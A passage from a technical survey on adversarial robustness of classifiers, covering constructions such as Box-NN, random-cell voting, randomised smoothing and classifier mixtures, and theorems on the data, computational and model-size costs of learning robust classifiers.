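The paper turns the sufficient condition into a practical classifier called Box-NN, which replaces the unknown class sets with labelled boxes learned from data. A box specifies an allowed interval for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their intervals. The classifier picks the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1, so the label stays the same if the number of changed pixels is less than half the gap between the distance to the nearest box and the distance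 to the nearest box with another label. The argument is the same as for the distance scores, but with pixel counts instead of lengths.

On MNIST, Box-NN has a guaranteed accuracy of at least 50% against changes to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the figures are 22 and 16 pixels. But Box-NN is somewhat less accurate against smaller attacks. Pal and colleagues report that good boxes are harder to learn on more complicated datasets, although the theorem still applies to them.

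## Constructions that turn an accurate classifier into a robust one

Distance scores, nearest-neighbour rules and learned boxes produce a robust classifier from the data alone. Another approach is to repair a very accurate classifier, which ordinary training already produces. Such a classifier can be fragile because its few mistakes are scattered among the data, or because its decision boundary runs too close to the data. Most repairs replace the label at a point with a majority vote over the labels of nearby points. It is hard to choose those points so that the vote removes old mistakes without creating new ones.

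### Voting inside random cells

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, start from a classifier $f$ for two classes that do not overlap. They can ask for its label at any point, but all they know about it is that its standard error $s$ is small. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide space at random into cells of diameter at most $D$.
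2. In each cell, find the label that $f$ gives to the larger share of the data there.
3. Give that label to the whole cell.

Suppose first that the classes are more than $D$ apart, so no cell contains data from both. The new classifier $g$ is then wrong in a cell only if $f$ mislabels at least half of the data in it. The standard error of $g$ is therefore at most $2s$, and if $f$ has zero standard error, so does $g$.

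Because $g$ gives each cell a single label, an attacker with radius $r$ can change the label only of inputs within $r$ of the edge of their cell. The cells are placed at random, so every input is unlikely to be that close to an edge. If the cells are cubes, each has side $D/\sqrt d$, and an input lies within $r$ of one of the $2d$ faces with probability at most $2d^{3/2}r/D$. A better partition uses balls around centres spread over the data, all with the same random radius. The balls are put in random order, and each cell is the part of a ball that no earlier ball covers. This lowers the probability to the order of $dr/D$.

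For classes that come closer together, let $S(D)$ be the smallest probability that we must remove from the data to leave the classes at least $D$ apart. With $D = dr/a$, where $a$ is any positive number, the theorem says that on average over the random partitions

$$\text{robust error}_r(g) \le 2\,S(dr/a) + 2s + O(a).$$

The least possible robust error at radius $r$ is $S(2r)$. The best classifier therefore needs a gap of $2r$ between the classes, while the guarantee needs a gap of $dr/a$. In 1,000 dimensions with $a = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 5,000 times smaller than the best possible one, even before counting the constant in $O(a)$.

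The construction can do much better than its guarantee. Take class A uniform on $[0,1]$ and class B uniform on $[1.2, 2.2]$, and let $f$ mislabel a segment of width 0.0002 every 0.02 along both intervals. Its standard error is 1%, but every input is within 0.01 of a mislabeled segment, so its robust error at that radius is 100%. With cells just under 0.2 long, the correct label wins the vote in every occupied cell, so $g$ has zero standard error. The theorem's proof bounds the robust error of $g$ at 12%, which is twice the original 1% plus 10% for inputs near the edge of a cell. If each empty cell takes the label of the nearest occupied one, the actual robust error of $g$ averages only about 0.025%, because most neighbouring cells have the same label and crossing between them doesn't change the prediction.

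Głuch and Urbanke improve the dependence on dimension in two cases. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface that does not bend too sharply, the surface's dimension replaces $d$. In the second case, the attacker knows $f$ and the algorithm but not the random partition, and the defender draws a new partition after every query. Then $\sqrt d$ replaces $d$.

### The concentric spheres and the choice of benchmark

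Głuch and Urbanke apply their theorem to the concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. If the cells are smaller than the gap of 0.3, the robust error is at most $2s + O(rd)$, where $s$ is the standard error, $r$ the perturbation radius and $d$ the dimension. This bound guarantees a robust error below a target $\eta$ for perturbation radii up to the order of $(\eta - 2s)/d$. With the constants in the proof, that is a few millionths for 500 dimensions, a standard error of 1% and a target of 10%.

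Głuch and Urbanke do not compare this radius with the 0.15 that the threshold at 1.15 achieves. They compare $g$ only with classifiers whose standard error is at least $s$, on the grounds that the output should compete with classifiers no better than the input. Concentration of measure limits how robust such classifiers can be. They estimate that none of these classifiers can meet the target beyond a radius of the order of $\log(\eta/s)/d$, so that their construction loses at most a factor of the order of

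$$\frac{\log(\eta/s)}{\eta - 2s},$$

whatever the dimension.

This estimate is too favourable because it assumes that expanding a cap of mistakes by $r$ multiplies its probability by about $(1+r)^d$, which is reasonable only for caps of exponentially small probability. At a fixed error rate, the relevant distance is of the order of $1/\sqrt d$, as in the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues. In 500 dimensions, a classifier whose only mistakes form a cap covering 2% of the inner sphere has a standard error of 1%, and its robust error stays below 10% up to a radius of about 0.054. The guarantee therefore falls short of even the restricted benchmark by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$.

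The benchmark can also exclude classifiers that the construction produces. In the example with specks, $f$ has a standard error of 1% and $g$ has none. If $f$ starts with zero standard error, the benchmark excludes nothing, the comparison again includes the threshold at 1.15, and the factor above becomes infinite. The theorem still applies, but the radius it guarantees is only of the order of $\eta/d$.

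### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes the vote over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in $x$, many times over, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Let $p_A$ be the share of votes for the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the label stays the same under every $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than

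$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two classes, the guaranteed radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 1.16 for a vote of 99% and 0.13 for a vote of 60%.

For two classes the proof is short. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, by an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Its share of votes for A after the move is

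$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Since $f$ might be that very classifier, no larger radius follows from the vote alone.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it can be used with networks of any size. In practice the shares are estimated from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of failure. The theorem guarantees that the label is constant, but not that it is correct. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had a standard accuracy of 67% and a guaranteed accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, the standard accuracy was 44%, and the guaranteed accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

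Smoothing can reduce accuracy because it takes a majority vote over the labels $f$ gives to noisy inputs, which are far from the data. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates typically has length $\sigma\sqrt d$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and $\sigma = 0.5$, that is about 194, roughly a hundred times the radii at issue. A small standard error does not constrain the labels $f$ gives that far from the data.

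Głuch and Urbanke give an example in which smoothing raises a classifier's standard error from zero to 50%. Their data fill two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. Let $f$ answer "negative" inside the left disc and "positive" everywhere else, which gives it zero standard error. With enough noise, most noisy copies of any point land outside the left disc, so the smoothed classifier always answers "positive" and is wrong on half the data. They give a noise level of 1.48, but 0.85 is already enough. A classifier that splits the plane halfway between the discs also has zero standard error, and smoothing leaves it unchanged because smoothing never moves a straight boundary. Whether smoothing preserves zero standard error therefore depends on how the classifier labels points outside the discs, which no test on the data would examine.

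High dimension makes the problem worse. If $f$ assigns a label only inside a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the smoothed classifier never outputs that label once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.018, because adding noise to even the centre of the ball then usually gives a point outside it.

### When a vote erases an island

In the island example, a sliver of class B on $[-0.01, 0.01]$ lies between two stretches of class A. Let $f$ output B within 0.055 of zero, which is halfway across the gap on each side, and A elsewhere. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.03$ preserves the island and keeps standard error at zero. The guaranteed radius is at least 0.041 at every data point, close to the limit of 0.045 for these classes.

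With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise moves the point 0 out of the B region 58% of the time. Class A therefore gets the majority vote even at the centre, and smoothing removes a region that $f$ had labelled correctly. Standard error rises from 0 to 0.5%, while robust error at radius 0.2 falls from 9.1% to 0.5%, the lowest possible value, so removing the region is worthwhile at that radius. In the example with two discs, removing a region has no benefit, since a classifier with zero standard error can withstand any perturbation smaller than 1. Smoothing removes regions that are small compared with the noise, whether or not robustness requires it.

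*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same effect in trained classifiers, where bounded decision regions shrink as $\sigma$ grows and accuracy on their classes drops. The loss can be very uneven across classes. In an image experiment in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), a classifier trained on noisy images and smoothed with $\sigma = 0.12$ correctly classified 92% of images in its best class but only 67% of cats.

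Some averaging beyond the attack radius $r$ is still useful. Zhang and colleagues analyse a classifier that fits polynomials to the labels within small boxes. When the probability of each label changes at a bounded rate and data are plentiful, they choose a box width of order $\sqrt r$, which is about 0.1 for $r = 0.01$, up to a constant factor.

One natural fix for smoothing is to weight each vote by the density of the data, so that empty regions do not count. This fixes the example with two discs, but a dense cluster of errors can then outweigh everything around it. In Głuch and Urbanke's construction of such a case, the positive class consists of $e^{0.04d}$ small clusters on a sphere of radius $\rho$, every two at least $1.2\rho$ apart, and one more cluster at the centre that is $e^{0.03d}$ times as dense as the others. The classifier $f$ mislabels only the central cluster, which holds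 about $e^{-0.01d}$ of the class, so the standard error is exponentially small.

Now choose $\sigma$ so that a vote from distance $\rho$ counts $e^{-0.025d}$ times as much as a vote from close by. For an input in one of the outer clusters, the votes weigh as follows:

- Its own cluster has weight 1.
- The central cluster has weight $e^{0.03d} \cdot e^{-0.025d} = e^{0.005d}$.
- All other outer clusters together have weight at most $e^{0.04d} \cdot e^{-0.036d} = e^{0.004d}$.

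In high dimensions the central cluster wins, and the smoothed classifier mislabels every outer cluster. Głuch and Urbanke put its standard error at no less than 25%, and it is in fact close to 50%, since these clusters make up nearly the whole positive class and half of the data are positive. In 1,000 dimensions the standard error of $f$ is about 0.002%. (They print the larger exponents 0.118 and 0.108, but a high-dimensional sphere has no room for that many points so far apart. The smaller exponents lead to the same conclusion.)

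Cells prevent this because a mistake can vote only within its own cell. Smoothing lets a single dense clump vote in exponentially many places.

### Smoothing with a limit on the damage

One can also choose the input classifier so that smoothing cannot harm it much. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, do this for half-spaces, the classifiers with a single flat boundary. They assume that the data has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a density whose logarithm is concave, as it is for a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a convex body. The labels can be arbitrary, and they aim for a standard error close to $\text{opt}$, the lowest of any half-space.

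The fastest known learners for this task return the sign of a polynomial instead of a half-space. Such a classifier can be accurate and still have a decision boundary close to many inputs. For Gaussian data, 55% of inputs lie within 0.01 of a change in the sign of the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{100}$, compared with 0.8% for the boundary of a half-space through the origin.

Lange and Vasilyan therefore fit the polynomial under two constraints. The probability that random noise changes the label, averaged over inputs, must be small, and few inputs may be "isolated", meaning that noise changes their label most of the time. They then convert the polynomial to labels, using up to four cut-offs in different slabs of space, and smooth the result by flipping the label wherever noise changes it too often. The probability of isolated inputs controls how much standard error this smoothing can add. In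 the example with two discs, every input in the left disc is isolated at a noise level of 1.5, so a limit on isolated inputs would have ruled out that $f$.

For any accuracy parameter $\varepsilon \ge d^{-1/7}$, the final classifier has a standard error of at most $\text{opt} + O(\varepsilon)$, and the probability that an input lies within distance $r$ of a point the classifier labels differently is $O(r + \varepsilon)$. The robust error is at most the sum of these two bounds. Even if a half-space labels all the data correctly, the theorem allows a standard error of order $\varepsilon$, so it does not guarantee zero standard error. The robust error could not be zero in that case unless one class were empty, because a flat boundary splits a log-concave distribution into two classes that touch.

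The condition on $\varepsilon$ is very restrictive. In 1,000 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.37, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires ten million dimensions. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that robustness need not slow this kind of learning. The time and sample size, $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, match those of the fastest known learner without a robustness guarantee.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

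A different repair leaves the accurate network alone and adds a second network trained for robustness. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average the probabilities that the two networks assign to each class. If the accurate network gives class $i$ probability $p_i(x)$ and the robust one gives it $q_i(x)$, the mixture picks the class with the highest value of

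$$(1-w)\,p_i(x) + w\,q_i(x),$$

where the weight $w$ is at least one half. Define $t = (1-w)/w$. If the robust network's first choice leads every other class by at least $t$ at all points within $r$ of $x$, the mixture keeps that label throughout. An attacker who controls the accurate network completely can favour another class by at most $1-w$, and the robust network's lead contributes at least $wt = 1-w$. With $w = 0.8$, the required lead is 25 percentage points.

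In Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, the accurate network puts all its probability on its first choice, which makes it possible to say exactly when the mixture preserves its clean predictions. Where the accurate network correctly predicts class $y$, the mixture is also correct, ties aside, if and only if

$$\max_i q_i(x) - q_y(x) < t.$$

The mixture therefore inherits zero standard error from the accurate network exactly when the robust network never prefers a wrong class by $t$ or more, except on a set of probability zero. (The paper states the condition with the robust network's lead over its second choice. That is the same thing when the true class is the second choice, as it must be with two classes. But if the robust network gives a wrong class 50%, another wrong class 45% and the true class 5%, the lead is only 5 points, and the mixture with $w = 0.8$ is still wrong,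 by 40% to 24%.)

Both conditions can hold only if the robust network is more confident in its correct answers under attack than in its mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bai and colleagues find this pattern in many robust networks and strengthen it with a simple transformation of the network's output scores. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the accurate network classified 91.4% of images correctly without an attack and 0% under attack, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the robust network and 83.1% and 41.8% for the mixture. The mixture recovered about half of the lost accuracy while losing less than one percentage point of robustness. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy. Such a mixture only preserves robustness that the robust network already has.

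The weight can also vary with the input. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) proves that if no point is within $r$ of data from two classes, some choice of weights makes the mixture correct wherever at least one of the networks is correct. The proof sets the weight to 0 where the accurate network is right and to 1 where it is wrong. With two classes, this weight and the accurate network's prediction together determine the correct label, so finding the ideal weights is as hard as the original problem. With a trained approximation of the weights, the mixture reached 85.2% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and 38.7% under attack.

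| Construction | Assumptions | Guarantee at radius $r$ | Does zero standard error survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in random cells (Głuch and Urbanke) | Two classes that do not overlap; unlabelled data for the votes | Average robust error at most $2S(dr/a) + 2s + O(a)$ | Yes, if the gap between classes exceeds the cell diameter |
| Randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | None about $f$ | Constant label wherever $R > r$; no bound on the error | Not in general |
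| Constrained polynomial with smoothing (Lange and Vasilyan) | Log-concave data; comparison with the best half-space | Robust error at most $\text{opt} + O(r + \varepsilon)$ | Not guaranteed |
| Mixture with fixed weight (Bai and colleagues) | A second, robust network; $w \ge 1/2$ | Robust network's label wherever its lead is at least $t$ throughout the radius | With a one-hot accurate network that has it, only if the robust network never prefers a wrong class by $t$ or more |
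| Mixture with ideal weights (Bai and colleagues) | No point within $r$ of two classes; knowledge of where the accurate network errs | Correct wherever either network is | Yes, if the accurate network has it |

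## The case that such classifiers exist but are expensive to learn or represent

Some researchers think that robust classifiers in general, like the ideal mixture weights, exist but are hard to find. They assume that a good robust classifier exists because people recognise most images correctly despite small changes, and they ask how much data, computation or complexity it requires. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) adds that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one.

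Many of the proofs use data in which a tiny feature reveals the label and a larger pattern also determines it but is hard to learn or compute. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to use the larger pattern. How much these theorems matter in practice depends largely on whether natural data have this structure.

### One example or many

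*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known result on data, which does not need a hidden pattern. It studies two equally frequent Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$ and every feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. Given a single example $x$ with label $y$, the linear classifier with weights $yx$ has a standard error of at most 1%. For robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $r$, a number of examples of order $r^2\sqrt d$ is enough, and every algorithm needs at least about $r^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

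Suppose there are 10,000 features with means of $+1$ or $-1$ and a standard deviation of 5. The weights learned from one example are the correct pattern of $\pm1$ plus noise with standard deviation 5. On a new input most of the noise cancels, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 inputs wrong. An attacker with $r = 0.5$ pushes every feature against the sign of its learned weight, so the effects of the noise add up instead of cancelling, and the robust error is above 99.9%. Averaging five examples lowers the robust error to about 44%, and averaging ten lowers it to about 0.5%. A classifier that knows the exact means has practically no standard or robust error.

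The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. Let $\theta$ be random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and let $m$ be the best estimate of $\theta$ from $n$ examples. Given these examples, a new positive input is Gaussian around $m$ and a new negative input is Gaussian around $-m$, with the same spread. If no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $r$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $m$ from positives and add it to negatives. Both classes then have the same distribution given the examples, so the robust error is at least one half. The coordinates of $m$ are typically of size $\sqrt n/\sigma$, and the largest exceeds that by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$. The attack therefore works until $n$ reaches the order of $r^2\sigma^2/\log d$, which is the stated bound.

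A small change to the data removes the need for extra examples. In a second task from Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness, although linear classifiers without rounding still need many. Most pixels in MNIST images are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to MNIST networks reduced the data they needed. CIFAR-10 has no such simple fix. An adversarially trained network classified the whole training set correctly under attack, but its accuracy on new images was 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack.

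### How large the price in data can be

Bubeck and colleagues show that learning a robust classifier often takes only a moderate number of examples. If the data come from one of $N$ candidate distributions, each with a robust classifier, then on the order of $\log N$ examples are enough for any fixed error target. The learner tests every candidate classifier under attack on the examples and keeps the best. The Gaussian task amounts to about $2^d$ candidates, so on the order of $d$ examples would be enough.

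Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, nevertheless construct a task whose price is exponential in the dimension. The first $d-1$ features are random signs, and an arbitrary function $\phi$ of those signs determines the label. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number $\delta$. A classifier that reads the last feature has zero standard error. A classifier that rounds the other features and applies $\phi$ has zero robust error at every $\ell_2$ radius below 1. But an attacker with radius $\delta$ can set the last feature to zero, and the training data contain no information about $\phi$ for combinations of signs that they do not include. Averaged over all functions $\phi$, the robust error after $n$ examples is at least

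$$\frac12 - \frac{n}{2^d}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 features are enough to keep the average robust accuracy below 51%.

This is compatible with the $\log N$ bound because there are $2^{2^{d-1}}$ possible functions $\phi$, so $\log N$ is exponential in $d$. The amount of data needed depends on how many robust rules the learner must regard as possible. Prach and Lampert also prove that the number of examples needed is never much more than exponential in $d$. If the data lie in the unit cube and some classifier has zero robust error at $\ell_\infty$ radius $r$, then $37\lceil 1/r\rceil^d$ examples give the nearest-neighbour rule an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius $r/2$.

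They then looked for the same structure in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Without the first 512 of the 3,072 components, the images keep only about 2% of their variance, yet a standard network still classified about 85% of new images correctly. The first 16 components hold about 72% of the variance, but a standard network trained on them reached only 43% on new images. On images with both groups of components but none of those in between, networks reached 86% standard accuracy but only 35% robust accuracy.

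So CIFAR-10 contains low-variance features that predict the label well and that a robust classifier cannot use. A robust classifier can still learn from the rest of the signal. In the theorem, robust accuracy stays near chance until the sample covers much of the cube, but on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised the guaranteed robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14 by about five percentage points, and one network trained on the full images reached 61.7%. At about five points per doubling, high robust accuracy would require a very large training set.

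### Learning from outside the class

Learning theorists usually fix a class of classifiers and ask how many examples a learner needs to do nearly as well as the best member, whatever distribution the examples come from. The standard measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. In standard learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that some finite number of examples is enough, and the learner can return the member that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove that this strategy can fail for robust learning even when the VC dimension is 1.

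The construction starts with $3m$ points, spaced so that an attacker cannot move any two of them to the same place. For every choice of $m$ of these points, the class contains a classifier that labels every location "positive" except for $m$ flaws, which are single locations, one within the attacker's reach of each chosen point. No two classifiers share a flaw.

If the data are spread evenly over $2m$ of the points, all with positive labels, the classifier whose flaws lie near the other $m$ points has zero robust error. But $m$ examples do not determine which of the unseen points carry data, so whichever member of the class a learner returns, on average at least a quarter of the data will lie next to a flaw. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for all values of $m$, so that no sample size is enough.

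The rule "always positive" would be perfect here, but it is not in the class. A majority vote among members of the class recovers it, because they all err in different places. The example also depends on an attacker who can find single points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a class for which learning to resist every perturbation takes more data than standard learning, but learning to resist all but a small share of them does not.

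Montasser and colleagues prove that some form of voting robustly learns every class with finite VC dimension, but their bound on the sample size can be exponential in that dimension. Two papers from 2026 reduce it to the level of standard learning. If some member of the class has zero robust error, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension $v$ divided by the target error, plus a term for the desired confidence. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains the voters on random resamples of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, train them on random subsets that include each example with probability one half, and also obtain the optimal rate when no member has zero robust error.

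In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out example $i$ and suppose that the vote is then wrong at some perturbed version $z_i$ of it. At least half of the voters trained without example $i$ are wrong at $z_i$, while every voter trained with it is right there. If this happens for $q$ examples, at least one sixteenth of all subsets produce voters that are wrong at a fifth or more of the points $z_i$. Each such mistake means that example $i$ is missing from the voter's subset, so any particular pattern of $q/5$ mistakes can arise from at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets. A class of VC dimension $v$ can produce only about $(eq/v)^v$ patterns, which is too few to account for that sixteenth unless $q \le 60v$. The chance of a robust mistake on a new example is therefore of order $v/n$.

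Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase sample complexity in the distribution-free setting. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the theorem compares worst cases for a fixed class. In the Gaussian task, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the general guarantee requires order $d$ examples with or without an attacker. Standard learning needs only one because that distribution is unusually easy. In Prach and Lampert's task, the class must contain a robust rule for every $\phi$, so its VC dimension is at least $2^{d-1}$. The small class that suffices for standard accuracy contains no robust classifier, so robustness is harder there because it requires a richer class.

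### A price that depends on the definition

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) studies monotone conjunctions, which require certain bits of a string to be 1. It compares the prediction on each perturbed string with that string's own true label (the error-region definition). The paper proves that no learner, whatever its computing power, can be robust after training on a polynomial number of uniformly random strings if the attacker can flip more than order $\log n$ of the $n$ bits.

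To see why, take two rules that use 40 bits each and share none. A random string satisfies a given rule about once in a trillion times, so a million examples will almost certainly all be negative, and the learner cannot tell which rule is true. Yet an attacker with 20 flips can turn 56% of all strings into ones that satisfy one rule but not the other. The learner's classifier is wrong about each of these strings under one of the two rules, so its average robust error is at least 28%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) generalises the argument to show that, for any $\kappa < 2$, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as $2^{\kappa b}$ when the attacker can flip $b$ bits, compared with order $n$ examples for standard learning.

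If the distribution can be arbitrary, an adversary who flips a single bit can make robust learning impossible. Suppose every example is the all-zeros string. The rules "bit 1 is 1" and "bits 1 and 2 are both 1" agree on that string but disagree once bit 1 is flipped, so a learner can't tell which rule is true from any amount of data.

All of this hardness disappears if the classifier is judged against the label of the original, unperturbed input. In the 40-bit example, a classifier that always answers "negative" then has a robust error of one in a trillion, however many bits the attacker flips. These theorems assume that the classifier must correctly label strings that practically never occur, so they have little bearing on image classifiers that only need to recover the original label.

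### The price in computation

Even when the data contain enough information, extracting it may take too long. Current methods cannot prove unconditionally that every algorithm would take too long, so Bubeck and colleagues work in the statistical query model. A learner in this model chooses a function of the input and label and receives the function's average over the distribution, up to a small error, instead of seeing individual examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, all fit this description.

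For any radii $M$ and $\varepsilon$, however large $M$ and however small $\varepsilon$, they construct a task in $d$ dimensions with three properties:

- A simple linear classifier solves it without an attacker, and a learner can find that classifier in polynomial time.
- A polynomial number of examples determines a classifier that is robust at $\ell_2$ radius $M$.
- Robust learning at radius $\varepsilon$ takes exponentially many statistical queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

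The hard part of the data looks Gaussian. Within a random low-dimensional subspace, the two classes follow well-separated distributions, designed so that many of their moments (averages of powers and products of the features) match those of the Gaussian. A query therefore returns almost the same answer wherever the subspace lies, unless the query happens to be aimed close to the right subspace, and there are exponentially many directions to try.

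The theorem does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for these too, but they have no proof. Nakkiran notes that related work obtains a similar result from standard cryptographic assumptions, which are also unproved. The high accuracy of ordinary networks on natural images is not evidence against this kind of hardness, because ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve in the construction too. There is no direct evidence for it either. The robust part of the signal in photographs would have to be almost undetectable by any simple statistic, but the steady gains from more data on CIFAR-10 suggest that much of it is detectable.

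Voting also adds a computational burden. Montasser considers learners that can use a class only through a routine that returns the member with the fewest robust mistakes on a given sample. For some classes of VC dimension $v$, a learner needs $2^{v+1}-1$ calls to the routine. With fewer calls, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, however much data it has. Standard learning needs only three calls. For many natural classes, such as half-spaces, robust learning needs only on the order of $v$ calls, so the exponential gap comes from unusual classes. For neural networks, the harder problem is implementing the routine, which adversarial training only approximates.

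### Simple classifiers that cannot be robust

Nakkiran sets learning aside and asks what form a robust classifier must take. In the first of two constructions, each of $n$ features is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 40,000 features, predicting the label from the sign of their sum gives a standard error of about 0.003%. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, while the sum averages only 800 in the direction of the correct label, so this classifier fails on practically every input under attack. Rounding each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding restores the original accuracy. The data resemble those of Tsipras and colleagues, but here the conflict between accuracy and robustness affects only linear classifiers and is not inherent in the task.

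For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves a numerical trade-off:

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^\gamma \ge 1,$$

where $\gamma > 0$ depends on the radius $r$ but not on $n$. If the classifier uses $k$ features, all of them are wrong at once with probability $0.49^k$, so the standard error is at least that large. To survive the attack, the average of the $k$ features, each multiplied by the label, must exceed $r$, although its expected value is only 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, limits the probability of this to $e^{-k(r-0.02)^2/2}$. Both quantities shrink exponentially in $k$, and choosing $\gamma$ to match the two rates gives the inequality. At $r = 0.5$, $\gamma$ is about 0.16, so a standard error of 1% implies a robust error of at least 52%. (Nakkiran gives the expected value as 0.01 and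 states the theorem for radii above 0.01, but $0.51 - 0.49 = 0.02$, and below that radius the plain sum is robust when $n$ is large.)

Rounding adds very little complexity, so Nakkiran gives a second construction in which the robust classifier must be exponentially complex. In its simplest version, which is essentially the task that Prach and Lampert later used, each input contains a tiny feature that reveals the label and a string of random bits that determines the label through a function $g$. Nakkiran chooses $g$ so that no algorithm running in less than exponential time can predict its output noticeably better than by guessing. Once the attacker erases the tiny feature, a robust classifier must compute $g$. Such functions exist, since a random function almost always qualifies. But Nakkiran concedes that they are unlikely to occur in nature, and proving that any particular, naturally defined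 function is this hard would require unproved assumptions.

In both constructions the simple classifier withstands random noise but not an attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, observe the same combination in trained networks. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, their attacks succeeded on about 90% of the test images. Only 2.6% of those images changed label under any of 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as large as the attack. This agrees with Nakkiran's account but hardly supports it, because any nearly flat boundary close to the data behaves this way in high dimensions, where a random perturbation points mostly along the boundary rather than across it.

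### Exponentially large networks for separated classes

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that robust classification can require a very large network even when there is a gap between the classes. They consider ReLU networks, classes in the unit cube that are at least $G$ apart, and an attacker who can move inputs by any fixed fraction of $G/2$. Some such classes can be separated perfectly by a flat boundary, yet every network with fewer than about $G^{-(d-1)/6}$ parameters, where $d$ is the input dimension, has a robust error above a positive constant. For $G = 0.2$ and $d = 784$, the size of an MNIST image, this bound is about $10^{91}$ parameters, up to a constant factor.

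The proof again relies on a tiny feature. The construction starts with a grid of points, spaced at least $G$ apart, on the plane where the last coordinate is one half. It then raises the points of one class slightly off the plane and lowers the others by the same amount. The plane separates the classes, but an attacker can move every point back onto it. A robust network must therefore reproduce the labels from the grid positions alone, and those labels can be arbitrary. The grid has about $G^{-(d-1)}$ points, so the networks need a VC dimension of that order to fit every labelling. Since the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, the network must be exponentially large in $d$.

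This is a worst case over all labellings of the grid, and natural labels are not arbitrary. Li and colleagues make a similar point about another of their theorems, which shows that even zero standard error can require exponentially large networks if the only assumption is a gap between the classes. Ordinary networks classify images well, so images must have far more structure than the gap alone.

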